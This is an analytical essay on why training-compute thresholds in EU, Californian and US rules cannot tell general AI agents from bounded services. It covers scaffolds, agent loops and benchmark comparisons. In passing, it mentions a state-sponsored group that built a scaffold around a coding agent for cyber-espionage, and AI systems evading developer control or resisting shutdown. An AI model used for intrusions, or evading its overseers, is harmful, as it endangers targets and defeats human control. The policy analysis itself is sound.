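# Why training-compute controls cannot distinguish agent building from service building

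## Base models, agents and services

Training-compute controls place legal duties on an AI developer once the amount of computation used to train a model passes a fixed threshold, regardless of what the model will do afterwards. This matters to people who worry mainly about agents, which are systems that pursue goals on their own over long periods, and much less about services such as translation, however good. Whether a limit on training can slow the building of agents without affecting services depends on how companies build each, and they now commonly build both from the same models.

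### From the training run to the product

Almost every general-purpose AI system today uses a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During the main training run, or pre-training, the developer passes vast amounts of text, images or sound through the network, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. Text is split into tokens, each about the size of a short word or a piece of a longer one, and the task is usually to predict the next token from the ones before it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes runs that use tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The result of pre-training is a base model, a large model that no one has yet adapted to a particular use.

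The unit of calculation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Training compute is a total number of FLOP, not a speed (chip makers quote speeds, in FLOP per second). A rule of thumb gives the total. Each token that passes through the network costs about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the weights costs about four more. So:

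training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion training tokens comes to 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Inference means running a trained model to produce output, without changing its weights. It needs only the two operations per weight for each token. The same model would use about 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP to read a 10,000-token contract and write a translation of equal length, less than a billionth of its training compute.

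A base model continues whatever text it receives, which makes it a poor product. Post-training covers all the training after the main run. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on chosen examples, such as a large set of radiological images. In reinforcement learning, the developer scores the model's outputs and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates post-training as only moderately compute-intensive, and notes that researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples generated by stronger ones. It also reports that since January 2025 gains in ability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at inference, whereas earlier gains came mostly from larger training runs.

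Developers build ordinary software around a model. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that connects several models to a chat window, web access and filters. Developers call the software a scaffold when it gives a model tools, memory and a loop of repeated calls. A company can write a scaffold for a model it did not train. It may rent access to a model that stays on the model developer's servers, or use an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and run on their own hardware. The model's developer cannot recall open weights after release, and users can remove the safeguards more easily.

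### Agents and services

A general agent pursues open-ended goals across many domains, choosing and taking its own steps. A bounded service performs a specified task within set limits and then stops. They differ in how broad their goals are, how long they act without a person checking, which tools they can use, and whether their task has an end.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, arrived at a similar set after comparing seven definitions from computer science. They grade systems from 0 to 5 on generality, autonomy, efficacy (the power to change their surroundings) and goal complexity. Goal complexity is slightly different from whether a task ends, since keeping a shelf stocked is a simple task that never ends, while a game of Go ends but takes a long chain of moves to win.

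Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's ratings show that the dimensions can vary separately. A Waymo driverless car gets a 4 for autonomy and a 2 for generality, since it does one family of things with very little help. ChatGPT-3.5, as a plain chat program, gets a 2 for autonomy and a 3 for generality. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools scores no higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on generality and one level higher on every other dimension. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and the two chat systems run on different models, so comparing them cannot isolate what the tools add. But they also write that the profile of a single underlying model "may vary hugely" with its environment and scaffold.

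Other researchers have started to use the scheme. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) adopts all four dimensions, and *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of 21 scholarly works, lists autonomy and goal complexity among its agentic attributes. A list of attributes would still need more work before an inspector could apply it as a test.

The same weights could run every version of a coding assistant, from a plain service to a general agent or something close to one. The simplest version finishes the line that a programmer is typing, and the programmer accepts or rejects each suggestion. A fuller version writes a whole function on request. With permission to edit files and run tests, the assistant can work for twenty minutes until the tests pass. If it receives a bug report in the evening, by morning it may have read the code, tried several repairs and submitted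 one for review. In the last version, someone tells it to keep improving the product, gives it access to customer complaints and the live servers, and lets it pick its own tasks. Nobody could say with confidence at which step the service became an agent. A cut-off based on hours of unsupervised work would also become outdated, because the complexity of the software tasks that agents can complete doubles about every seven months, according to an estimate in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

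### Drexler's world of services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, based a forecast on the difference between agents and services. He proposed "comprehensive AI services", a growing stock of systems that each perform tasks for a client and together cover everything people want done, including the development of new services. Most earlier writing on advanced AI had imagined a single powerful agent that improves itself and then acts on the world. In Drexler's account, general intelligence belongs to the whole stock and its capacity to grow, no single system has to contain it, and agents are one class of product among many.

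Drexler's central example is translation, a task that ends once the system has turned the input text into output text. A translator would do better work if it drew on deep knowledge of history, chemistry and human psychology, but that knowledge would give it no reason to plan beyond the translation. If the developer optimises it for quality and economy, any computation spent on other ends is wasted. Drexler argues more generally that even superhuman ability can go into services that deliver bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time. Goals that theorists expect a powerful agent to have, such as acquiring money or avoiding shutdown, would only interfere with that work.

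Drexler's main distinction is between bounded and open-ended work, which is different from the distinction between agents and other systems. In a 2018 talk, Drexler said that researchers have no sharp definition of an agent, and was inclined to call a system an agent if it is best understood as directed toward goals, planning, and interacting with the world. A self-driving car is an agent in this sense, and it is also a service. One of the dangerous cases in the talk is a learning system with unrestricted access to the internet and an open-ended goal of making money.

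In the world that Drexler describes, advanced services could include building dangerous agents, and he thinks someone will probably build highly general agents unless others actively prevent it. Part of the proposed answer is to develop security services first, design them through mock contests between attackers and defenders, and deploy them with far greater resources than a hostile agent could gather. That plan needs services to stay ahead of agents. A control that slowed all large AI projects equally would hold back the defence along with the threat, so a government pursuing this plan would have to know which projects were building agents and which were building services. But Drexler's report finds "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents.

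People may also be unwilling to settle for services. In his *Book Review* of Drexler's report (2019), Scott Alexander suspected that agents would be more effective and that somebody would therefore build them. He also asked how far designers can separate agency from thought, since a good thinker has to choose what to look at and whose advice to seek. Drexler's answer to the competitive pressure is that strategic decisions unfold slowly enough for people to choose among options that an AI system prepares, and that those in charge will want to keep their authority. That seems right for generals and heads of government, but it is less convincing for a small-business owner who wants the income and would happily stop looking at the accounts.

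### Many products from one model

The report came out in January 2019, a month before OpenAI published GPT-2, an early large language model. The field then developed in a way the report had not foreseen, and a customer can now ask the same chatbot to plan a campaign and to design a rocket. Drexler had expected translation, theorem proving and aircraft design to come from "substantially distinct computational systems", and saw no compelling advantage in training one undifferentiated system on radically different tasks. Alexander's *Book Review* naturally concluded that nobody could ask a campaign-planning service to design a rocket, any more than they could ask Photoshop to run a spreadsheet.

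In *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that the 2019 picture of comprehensive AI services (CAIS) had overlooked foundation models, another name for base models. Training a new model from scratch for every task is wasteful when developers can train one large model and adapt it cheaply to each. Barnett illustrates this with invented prices. If automating each task costs $1 trillion, companies will automate the economy slowly, starting with the most profitable tasks. If $999 billion of that buys general ability that every task can share, the first task still costs $1 trillion, but each later one costs $1 billion.

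When developers train a base model first, most of the training compute, and the part that is easiest to notice, goes into a system that has no particular purpose yet. Giving it a purpose takes much less. The exact proportions are debatable, but this split makes it hard to regulate training by purpose. If each system were trained separately, an inspector could look at a translator's training run and tell that it would produce a translator. Drexler's own example already pointed to this problem, since a translator with deep knowledge of chemistry and human motives needs very broad training.

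Readers of Barnett's essay disagreed about how much of Drexler's services model still held. One argued that the field had developed differently from Drexler's report, with three big laboratories and three big models instead of a modular economy. Barnett replied in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* that GPT-4, the leading model of the time, made no long-term plans and was "just a bounded service". The reader answered that companies sold language models as services for commercial reasons, which was little evidence of the models' underlying nature. Both had a point, since GPT-4 was bounded as most customers used it, but largely by the product rather than the weights. Developers that sold language models as services have since begun selling agents too, including ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists alongside their language models.

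Drexler reviewed the report in 2023 and thought its abstract model still fitted events quite well, even though language models were unlike anything he had anticipated. He had pictured specialised systems behind specialised services, but general ability makes specialised roles easier to fill, because a developer can adapt one model to a task with some fine-tuning or a well-written prompt. He conceded more on agents. Language models had considerably weakened the report's argument that packing every ability into one system would be needlessly complicated. General agents now seemed easier to build than he had thought, and likely to be developed, although he still knew of no persuasive case that they were worth the risk. He also observed that, depending on the prompt, a language model can play the role of a system with modest, bounded aims or one that plans world conquest.

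Two hypothetical firms rent the 100-billion-weight model from the calculation above. The first sells contract translation. Its software splits each contract into clauses, sends them to the model with a glossary of legal terms, reassembles the translated clauses and returns the document. The model has no access to tools, and the job ends when the customer has the file. The second firm connects the model to an email account, a web browser, a bank account and a store of notes, and instructs it to run and grow an online shop. The system chooses suppliers, sets prices, answers complaints and decides each morning what to do next, and no step completes the task. If this agent processes 100 million tokens in a month, it uses about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP of inference, the same amount the translation firm uses for 5,000 contracts. Both firms rely on the same 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, all of which the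 developer used before either firm became a customer.

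## Why a training-compute threshold treats agents and services alike

The translation firm and the firm with the shop-running agent rent the same model, which took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a little under the threshold for the European Union's strictest duties for general-purpose models. Suppose the developer trains a successor of the same size on twice as much text, and both firms switch to it. The successor is over the threshold, so its developer has new duties, although neither firm has changed what it does.

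### Counting the operations

In symbols, the rule of thumb for training compute is

C = 6 × N × D

with N for the number of weights, also called parameters, and D for the number of training tokens. The successor has 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, so

C = 6 × (1 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The same formula appears in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), for networks that use all their weights on every token. Developers may also calculate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds the chips ran, their top speed in FLOP per second, and the share of that speed they reached in practice. One of the Commission's worked examples assumes a chip with a top speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second, running at half that speed. Ten thousand such chips would need about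 four weeks to train the successor. Neither calculation takes the model's purpose into account.

### The legal lines

The guidelines explain how the Commission interprets the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. As a rule, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or make images or video from a written description. The provider, the company that puts the model on the market, must then document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Commission chose 10²³ because developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data.

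The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match those of the most advanced models, and classifies it as having "systemic risk". Its provider must also test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies reserve their chips well before a large run, so the deadline can fall before training begins. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds.

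California's SB 53, a 2025 law, sets its threshold ten times higher. It defines a "frontier model" as any foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the text reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack. The total includes the original run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes the law's duties as light. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a transparency report for each model they release, while smaller developers above the threshold must publish only a high-level report. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares California's law with the frontier-AI laws in New York and Illinois.

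The first compute threshold in force anywhere was in President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, which also used 10²⁶ operations. Companies above the line had to tell the government about models they were developing or planning to develop, report how they protected the weights, and share the results of tests in which people try to make the model misbehave (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). President Trump revoked the order on taking office, as the law-journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* records.

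Congress has not replaced it but has bills to consider. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House in July, used nearly the same definition as California, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations that includes reinforcement learning. It added tiers based on revenue and AI spending. A "very large" developer, for example, has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years.

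By December, Trahan had revised that bill and there were two rival proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three by who would test models and who could block them, but does not discuss which models they would cover. The July text therefore shows that compute was the trigger only for Trahan's bill as first introduced. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would let a federal AI centre order companies to limit "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is the obvious input, so the government could ration it under that draft, whether or not it is also the trigger.

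### What a registration records

Model registration means any duty to notify an authority of a model, or to have it listed or approved. In the European version, according to the European Commission, a provider whose model passes 10²⁵ FLOP should report the estimated compute to two significant figures and describe how it made the estimate. For the successor model, the reported figure would be 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The estimate may be off by up to 30%.

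The authorities mostly have to rely on the developer's own report of its training compute. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that neither the EU nor the United States has set up an independent technical means of checking a reported figure or whether a company has disclosed every relevant run.

The European procedure comes closest to addressing agents when a provider contests its model's classification. To argue that the model falls short of the most advanced ones, the provider has to submit evidence of its abilities, and the Commission strongly advises including the tools the model is expected to use as part of that evidence. A developer who promised to rent the model only to translators would probably not get an exemption, because the Commission does not accept existing or planned precautions as grounds for one.

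A single entry can also cover several products. In the Commission's reading, a model begins with the large pre-training run and remains the same model whatever the provider does to it afterwards. If the developer fine-tunes one copy of the successor for polite conversation and trains another to operate a web browser, it still has only one model to notify. Under a separate rule, a different company that heavily retrains the model can become a new provider.

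A transparency report under SB 53 must state the model's intended uses, but the developer of a general model will list many, and it writes the list before most of its customers have decided what to build. The AI Act also has requirements for AI systems, as distinct from models, and these fall on the firm that builds a product around the model. European law regulates use mostly through these requirements, which do not depend on training compute.

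### A cheap first filter

People who defend compute thresholds could accept all of this. Heim and Koessler, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, argue that training compute is the best available measure for identifying general-purpose models that deserve a closer look. They want regulators to use it as an initial filter, and then decide what precautions a model needs by testing what it can do.

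Part of the case for training-compute thresholds rests on scaling laws. Researchers have found that models trained with more compute make fewer errors. Fewer errors tend to go with greater ability, which brings more risk because people can misuse the model for harder things and because more people come to rely on it. Errors fall smoothly as compute grows, but ability rises less smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Small early versions could hardly add or subtract, and performance jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10²² FLOP.

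The other reasons for using a compute threshold are practical. A developer can calculate training compute easily, and can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model. The company that rents out the chips could confirm the figure without seeing any trade secrets. A developer who cuts training compute to stay under the threshold will generally end up with a weaker model, which makes the threshold harder to evade. Because compute costs money, a high threshold doesn't affect universities and small firms. Direct estimates of risk and tests of ability track danger better, but they are much harder to carry out and mostly come too late to serve as a first filter.

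Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for ability and "an even cruder proxy" for large-scale risk. Some models trained with a lot of compute will be harmless, and some trained with little will be dangerous. They expect most rules on AI to depend on something other than compute. Hooker had questioned the link between compute and risk and warned that thresholds would soon be out of date. Heim and Koessler reply that such problems matter less if the threshold only decides who gets a closer look.

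That seems a reasonable defence of the threshold as a filter. If the authorities want to know which twenty models in the world to test for the ability to help make bioweapons, the FLOP count is a sensible place to start. But the threshold was never meant to sort models by use, which becomes a problem when someone who worries mainly about agents expects it to hold agents back while services go ahead.

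### The argument

The case against using thresholds in that way has three premises.

1. A training-compute threshold responds only to the amount of compute used in training.
2. The same trained model can run a bounded service or a general agent.
3. Turning the model into an agent adds little or no training compute.

It follows that no value of the threshold lets the services through and stops the agents.

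A little algebra shows how much depends on the word "little". Call the compute in the shared model C, the extra training for the service s, the extra training for the agent a, and the threshold T. The rule applies to anything above T, so it catches the agent and spares the service only if

C + s ≤ T < C + a

If a scaffold is enough to turn the model into an agent, the extra training compute a is zero, and no threshold T can separate the agent from the service. If the agent instead needs fine-tuning worth 1% of the original run and the service needs none, T would have to lie between 1.2 × 10²⁵ and 1.212 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the successor model. The European notification gives compute to two significant figures, so it would show 1.2 × 10²⁵ for both versions, and its permitted error of 30% is thirty times the difference between them.

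Even a regulator with perfect measurements would have to set a single threshold for all developers. If a second company's base model took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and its agent also needed 1% more, the threshold for that company would have to be between 2 × 10²⁵ and 2.02 × 10²⁵. No number falls in both that range and the first company's. Even if agents needed 50% more compute than their base models, a substantial increase, the ranges would be 1.2 to 1.8 × 10²⁵ for the first company and 2 to 3 × 10²⁵ for the second, which still don't overlap. A single threshold works for the whole market only if every service has less training compute behind it than every agent. The argument therefore needs only a weaker version of the third premise, as long as base models come in a range of sizes.

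The argument fails if agent training comes to use far more compute. If it took ten times the compute of the base model, and services skipped it, the two ranges would overlap from 2 × 10²⁵ to 1.32 × 10²⁶, and a threshold of 10²⁶ would separate both companies' agents from their services.

### Where the premises could fail

The first premise describes a compute threshold with no other conditions, but the laws all add some. The EU and California both add a test of generality. In the European Commission's examples, a model that can only transcribe speech falls outside the rules even if its training took 10²⁴ FLOP, and so do models that only play chess or only predict the weather. If services were trained separately, as Drexler expected in 2019, this test would exempt a great many of them. But the test applies to the model's range of abilities, so it doesn't exempt a translation service that runs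 on a general-purpose model. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act also sort companies by revenue, regardless of whether they build agents or services.

Legislators have considered agents. The definition of catastrophic risk in SB 53, as Counsel Stack gives it, includes cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits "with no meaningful human oversight", and also a model that evades the control of its developer or user. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives bill required developers to have a process for spotting a "substantial modification", meaning a significant change in how they deploy a model, such as a new feature, that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Giving a model access to a bank account might well qualify. But these provisions apply only to models above the compute threshold, and they apply to all of them. The developer of a model that every customer uses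 for translation would also have to consider the risk of autonomous crime.

California's law comes close to stating the second premise, since a model must be "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks" to count as a foundation model. A developer could still train one large model for agents and another for services, but Barnett's point about the cost of starting again for every task suggests that few will want to.

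Distillation is a more realistic way for the two uses to end up on opposite sides of the threshold. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, and the small one is cheaper to run. The European Commission says a provider need not add the large model's training compute to the small model's total. A translation firm might therefore move to a small model below the threshold to save money, while the shop agent stayed on the large one above it. The threshold would then separate them, but only because of the firm's running costs. The firm could move back, or an agent with less demanding tasks could move to the small model too.

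The third premise is the most likely to stop holding as AI development changes. Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024 that fine-tuning usually took around 1% of pre-training compute, and up to about 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. They thought this was too small to count and proposed measuring only the pre-training run. Under that proposal the premise would hold automatically, because nothing a developer did after pre-training could change the total. But California and the EU both count later training, which matters more now that developers get much of their improvement from reinforcement learning.

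Suppose a base model took 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations and its developer adds 10% in reinforcement learning. The total is 1.045 × 10²⁶, so SB 53 covers the finished model but not the base. This is true whether the developer used the reinforcement learning to make an agent or to improve the model's mathematics or legal translation. A company that has paid for a better model will also want to sell services that run on it, so even very expensive agent training could end up supporting both agents and services. The argument that a compute threshold cannot distinguish the two therefore seems safe at present, though it could weaken if agents come to need a great deal of training that services have no use for.

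For the two firms, which both rent the successor model, the result is simple.

| Rule | Line (operations) | Model rented for translation | Model rented for the shop agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10²³ | in scope | in scope |
| EU, presumption of systemic risk | 10²⁵ | in scope | in scope |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | out of scope | out of scope |
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10²⁶ | out of scope | out of scope |
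| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | 10²⁶ | out of scope | out of scope |

In the EU, the developer files one entry that covers both uses and mentions neither firm. In California, the developer doesn't have to file anything based on the model's size. If the second firm closed the shop and went into translation, the EU entry would not change.

### A cap low enough to stop agents

The best objection accepts all three premises but disputes the conclusion. Capable agents need capable models, and capable models need a lot of compute. So a government could forbid all training above the threshold and set it low enough that nobody could build an agent worth worrying about. This would be much harsher than any of the laws above, which put duties on developers but leave them free to train.

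There is something to it, because agents are in one way more demanding than services. An agent that has to get 100 steps right in a row, with a 99% chance of success at each, will finish about 37% of the time. At 99.9% it will finish about 90% of the time. A contract translator with a 1% error rate per clause is already useful, since a lawyer can read the result and correct it. There may well be a range of model sizes that are good enough for many services and too unreliable for long unsupervised work. (The sums assume that every mistake is fatal. Real agents notice some of their mistakes and repair them, so the range is probably narrower than the figures suggest.)

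A training-compute cap can stop the more capable agents and leave some services alone, but it separates them by how good a model each job needs. An agent that reorders printer paper stays legal along with the spam filter, while a service that needs as good a model as the shop agent is blocked along with it.

The harm a training-compute threshold does to services depends on how many of them need a model large enough to cross it. By number of jobs, these may be a minority, since transcription, mail sorting, photograph labelling and routine translation can all run on modest models. But the services people most hope for from advanced AI do need large models. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* mentions drug discovery and healthcare, and Drexler's plan includes security services, such as a system that finds the flaws in a bank's software before a thief does. Contract translation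 probably falls in between. A small model could handle most clauses, but the firm would need the large one when a clause's meaning depended on another country's company law.

The cap would also have to be lower than it first appears. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that changes made after pre-training can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Suppose the worrying agents need the ability of the successor model, which took 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. To allow for improvements worth a twentyfold increase, the government would have to set the cap at 6 × 10²³ FLOP. The European Commission estimated that a language model with one billion parameters took 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train, so this cap would forbid a model a hundredth the size of the successor. Twentyfold is the top of the range, and a technique that helps a large model may do less for a small one. A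 fivefold allowance would put the cap at 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, still less than the training compute of the model that the two firms started with.

The government would also have to keep lowering the cap to maintain its effect. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports an estimate that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months. At that rate, a developer could reach the same ability after three years with a sixteenth of the compute, so the cap would have to fall from 6 × 10²³ to about 4 × 10²², roughly twice the level at which GPT-3 learned to add. A cap that fell at this pace would hold services at a fixed level of ability for as long as it held agents there, and it would not affect models trained before it took effect. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would not have allowed this policy, because the regulator it proposed could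 raise the compute threshold but not lower it.

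## Making an agent without further training

The scaffold for the online shop has to give the model a way to read email and move money, keep a record of what it has done, and call the model repeatedly. None of this adds to the training compute that an authority would count.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. The software first assembles a prompt, the text the model reads. The prompt contains the user's request, standing instructions, a description of each available tool and a few facts about the setting. The model then produces either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for example to list the files in a folder. If it requests a tool, the software carries out the request, adds the request and its result to the end of the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model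 produces a final answer.

In the online shop, the goal might be "run and grow this business". The model's first output could be a request to open the inbox. The software opens it and adds a complaint about a broken lamp to the model's input. The model's next output could be a request to refund $30, which the software passes to the bank. The model only produces text, and the software turns some of that text into actions.

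The whole procedure fits in a few lines of pseudocode:

```
history = [instructions, tool descriptions, goal]
repeat:
    output = model(history)
    if output contains no tool request:
        return output
    result = run_tool(output)
    history = history + [output, result]
```

Without the loop and the tools, this remains:

```
history = [instructions, request]
return model(history)
```

The shorter program is a single-answer service, and it calls the same model.

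The translation firm's software also runs in a loop, calling the model once for each clause of a contract. But the firm's programmer fixed the order of the calls in advance, and the software goes on to the next clause whatever the translation says. In the agent program, the model's output determines what happens next and when the work ends.

The Codex loop still stops when the model gives its final answer, so a shop that never closes needs something to restart the loop. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven agent programs, describes outer loops that do this without a person writing each new instruction. In one of these programs, OpenHands, a language model judges each finished run against the goal, and the software then restarts the agent or stops. A timer that starts the loop every morning might be enough for the shop.

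Giving an agent memory takes more work, because every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call, and the history grows with each step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the prompt reaches 100,000 tokens after 100 steps, and the software has sent the model about 5 million tokens in total. The provider can reuse most of the earlier computation because each prompt begins with the previous one. When the history gets too long, Codex replaces it with a condensed version. An agent that runs for months depends on how well these condensed versions preserve what matters, but condensing the history is also done with software and inference.

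### Agent programs on unmodified models

One of the smallest working examples is mini-swe-agent, an open-source coding agent by researchers at Princeton and Stanford. According to the project's page, *Mini SWE Agent*, the core of the agent is about 100 lines of Python, plus a little more to connect it to a model and a computer. Its only tool is bash, a standard command line, which the model can use to read and edit files and run programs. The agent doesn't need the special format that many models use for tool requests, so it can run with "literally any model".

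*CrossSWE* (November 2026), a test of work that spans several code repositories, ran the same version of mini-swe-agent, with the same settings, on five models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each run was limited to 300 steps and $10.

The small program, mini-swe-agent, does very well with a good model. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 642 tasks from real software projects. With Kimi K3, an open-weight model, mini-swe-agent completed 97.5% of them. GPT-6 Astra completed 96.9% in Codex, a program that Barbaste and colleagues put at about 1.1 million lines of code. The best result was 99.4%, for Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's own program, Claude Code. The projects had published their fixes before developers trained these models, so some of the success may come from memory, for the large programs as much as for the small one.

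Most of those million lines have little to do with whether the system is an agent. In the larger products, most of the code handles safety, the user interface and connections to other software. Barbaste and colleagues found variants of the same loop in all eleven programs, and the loop's sophistication did not predict benchmark scores.

A high score at fixing bugs doesn't make mini-swe-agent a general agent, because fixing a bug is a bounded task. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, comes closer. It has roughly half a million lines of code, and people can reach it through more than 20 messaging services. *EvoAgentBench* (2026) lists 26 built-in tools, including ones for files, shell commands, web browsing and memory. The same paper also tests Nanobot, which has seven core tools and about 4,000 lines of Python, so a fairly general agent can be a small program. OpenClaw uses adapters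 to connect to different companies' models, and *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026) describes the rest of the program as largely independent of the model.

OpenClaw is much less reliable than the coding agents. On Snorkel AI's *Knowledge Work* leaderboard of 122 long professional tasks, OpenClaw with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passes 36.1%, while the leading system, Gemini 4 Carbon in a different scaffold, passes 45.9%. Because OpenClaw fails more than half of these tasks, it is a poor choice to run a shop unattended, though it may still be useful to an owner who checks its work.

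The people who run these programs use the models unmodified, but the developers have already trained those models beyond the base stage, often for agent work. Raschka, in *Components of A Coding Agent*, notes that training a model for a particular scaffold usually helps, and that OpenAI has kept separate GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.3-Codex variants. So a firm that rents a finished model does no extra training, but the model's developer may have done some.

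### Improvements from outside the model

A scaffold can also make a model better at its work. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, use the term "non-model gains" for improvements that come from neither pre-training nor standard post-training. They distinguish three:

- **Inference gain** comes from spending more compute when the model runs, for instance by letting it reason for longer or make several attempts.
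- **Systems gain** comes from what developers build around a finished model, such as tools, elaborate prompts or teams of agents.
- **Asset gain** comes from giving the model something its developer never had, such as classified data or specialised military hardware.

Their definition of systems gain also includes fine-tuning for a narrow use, so it sometimes involves training. But their main examples need only software. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which gives a language model a code browser and a debugger, was the first language-model agent to find a zero-day, a security flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Claude Code for a cyber-espionage campaign. A company can keep its model's weights on its own servers, but once someone has worked out how to build such a scaffold, the method can spread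 freely.

These cases show what people have achieved with scaffolds, but not how much the scaffolds contributed. *MacAgentBench* (2026) compared the same models in different software, including OpenClaw and a simpler baseline, on Mac desktop tasks. On tasks for which OpenClaw had a ready-made "skill", Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 89.4% of the time in OpenClaw and 55.9% in the baseline. On tasks without such a skill, the advantage largely disappeared, and five of the eight models did worse in OpenClaw. The gain seems to have come mostly from the task-specific skills.

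Other comparisons point to smaller effects. Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds each. The choice of scaffold changed GLM-5.3's score by 0.9 percentage points, Kimi K3's by 1.7, and that of Inkling, the weakest of the three, by 7.5. All three scaffolds already had a loop and a command line, so the experiment measured the value of extra features, not the value of making a model an agent. *WildClawBench* (Ding, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the scaffold moved one model's score by as much as 18 points on a more varied set of tasks, including email and scheduling.

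Changing the model usually affects an agent's performance more than changing the software around it. Ding and colleagues ran 19 models in OpenClaw with the same instructions and tools, and scores ranged from 19.3% for Grok 4.20 Beta to 62.2% for Claude Opus 4.7. On the 51 hardest tasks in Dan and colleagues' benchmark, mini-swe-agent solved 88.2% with Kimi K3 and 52.9% with Claude Haiku 5.5. In *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a set of tests on research work, MiniMax-M2.7 scored between 56.1% and 58.1% whatever software surrounded it, while the best combination, mini-swe-agent with Claude Opus 4.7, scored 68.3%. The models in these studies differ in age, data and post-training as well as in training compute, so the results show that the model limits the agent, but not how much of that limit is due to compute.

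Goemans and colleagues discuss this limit as an objection to their own argument, since regulators might as well concentrate on the most advanced models if the most impressive agents all run on them. They answer that widely available models keep improving, so more people can build something dangerous even if only a few companies have the best systems. They want to add other controls, including monitoring by cloud companies, to model regulation rather than replace it. Their answer seems right about ability, but better software can improve a service as well as an agent, just as access to a legal database makes a translator better.

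### Paying at inference instead of in training

Inference gain is a more direct challenge to compute thresholds, because extra inference can make up for missing training. Goemans and colleagues cite Qwen3-4B, a small model that matched larger reasoning models such as o3-mini when researchers had it generate many solutions and combine them repeatedly. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, generally the better model, on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. But inference gain often depends on earlier training. Extra inference did little for older models, and reinforcement learning made later ones better at using it.

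Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argued that this could break the whole approach of regulating by training compute. He measures compute in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, and offers a rule of thumb:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of extra inference

A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times its usual inference would perform roughly like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, since the rule gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. Its training compute would still be below the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and the Californian one of 10²⁶. By the same rule, the 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP model that the two firms first rented would need only about twice its usual inference to match a model at the European threshold, and about 56 times to match one at the Californian threshold.

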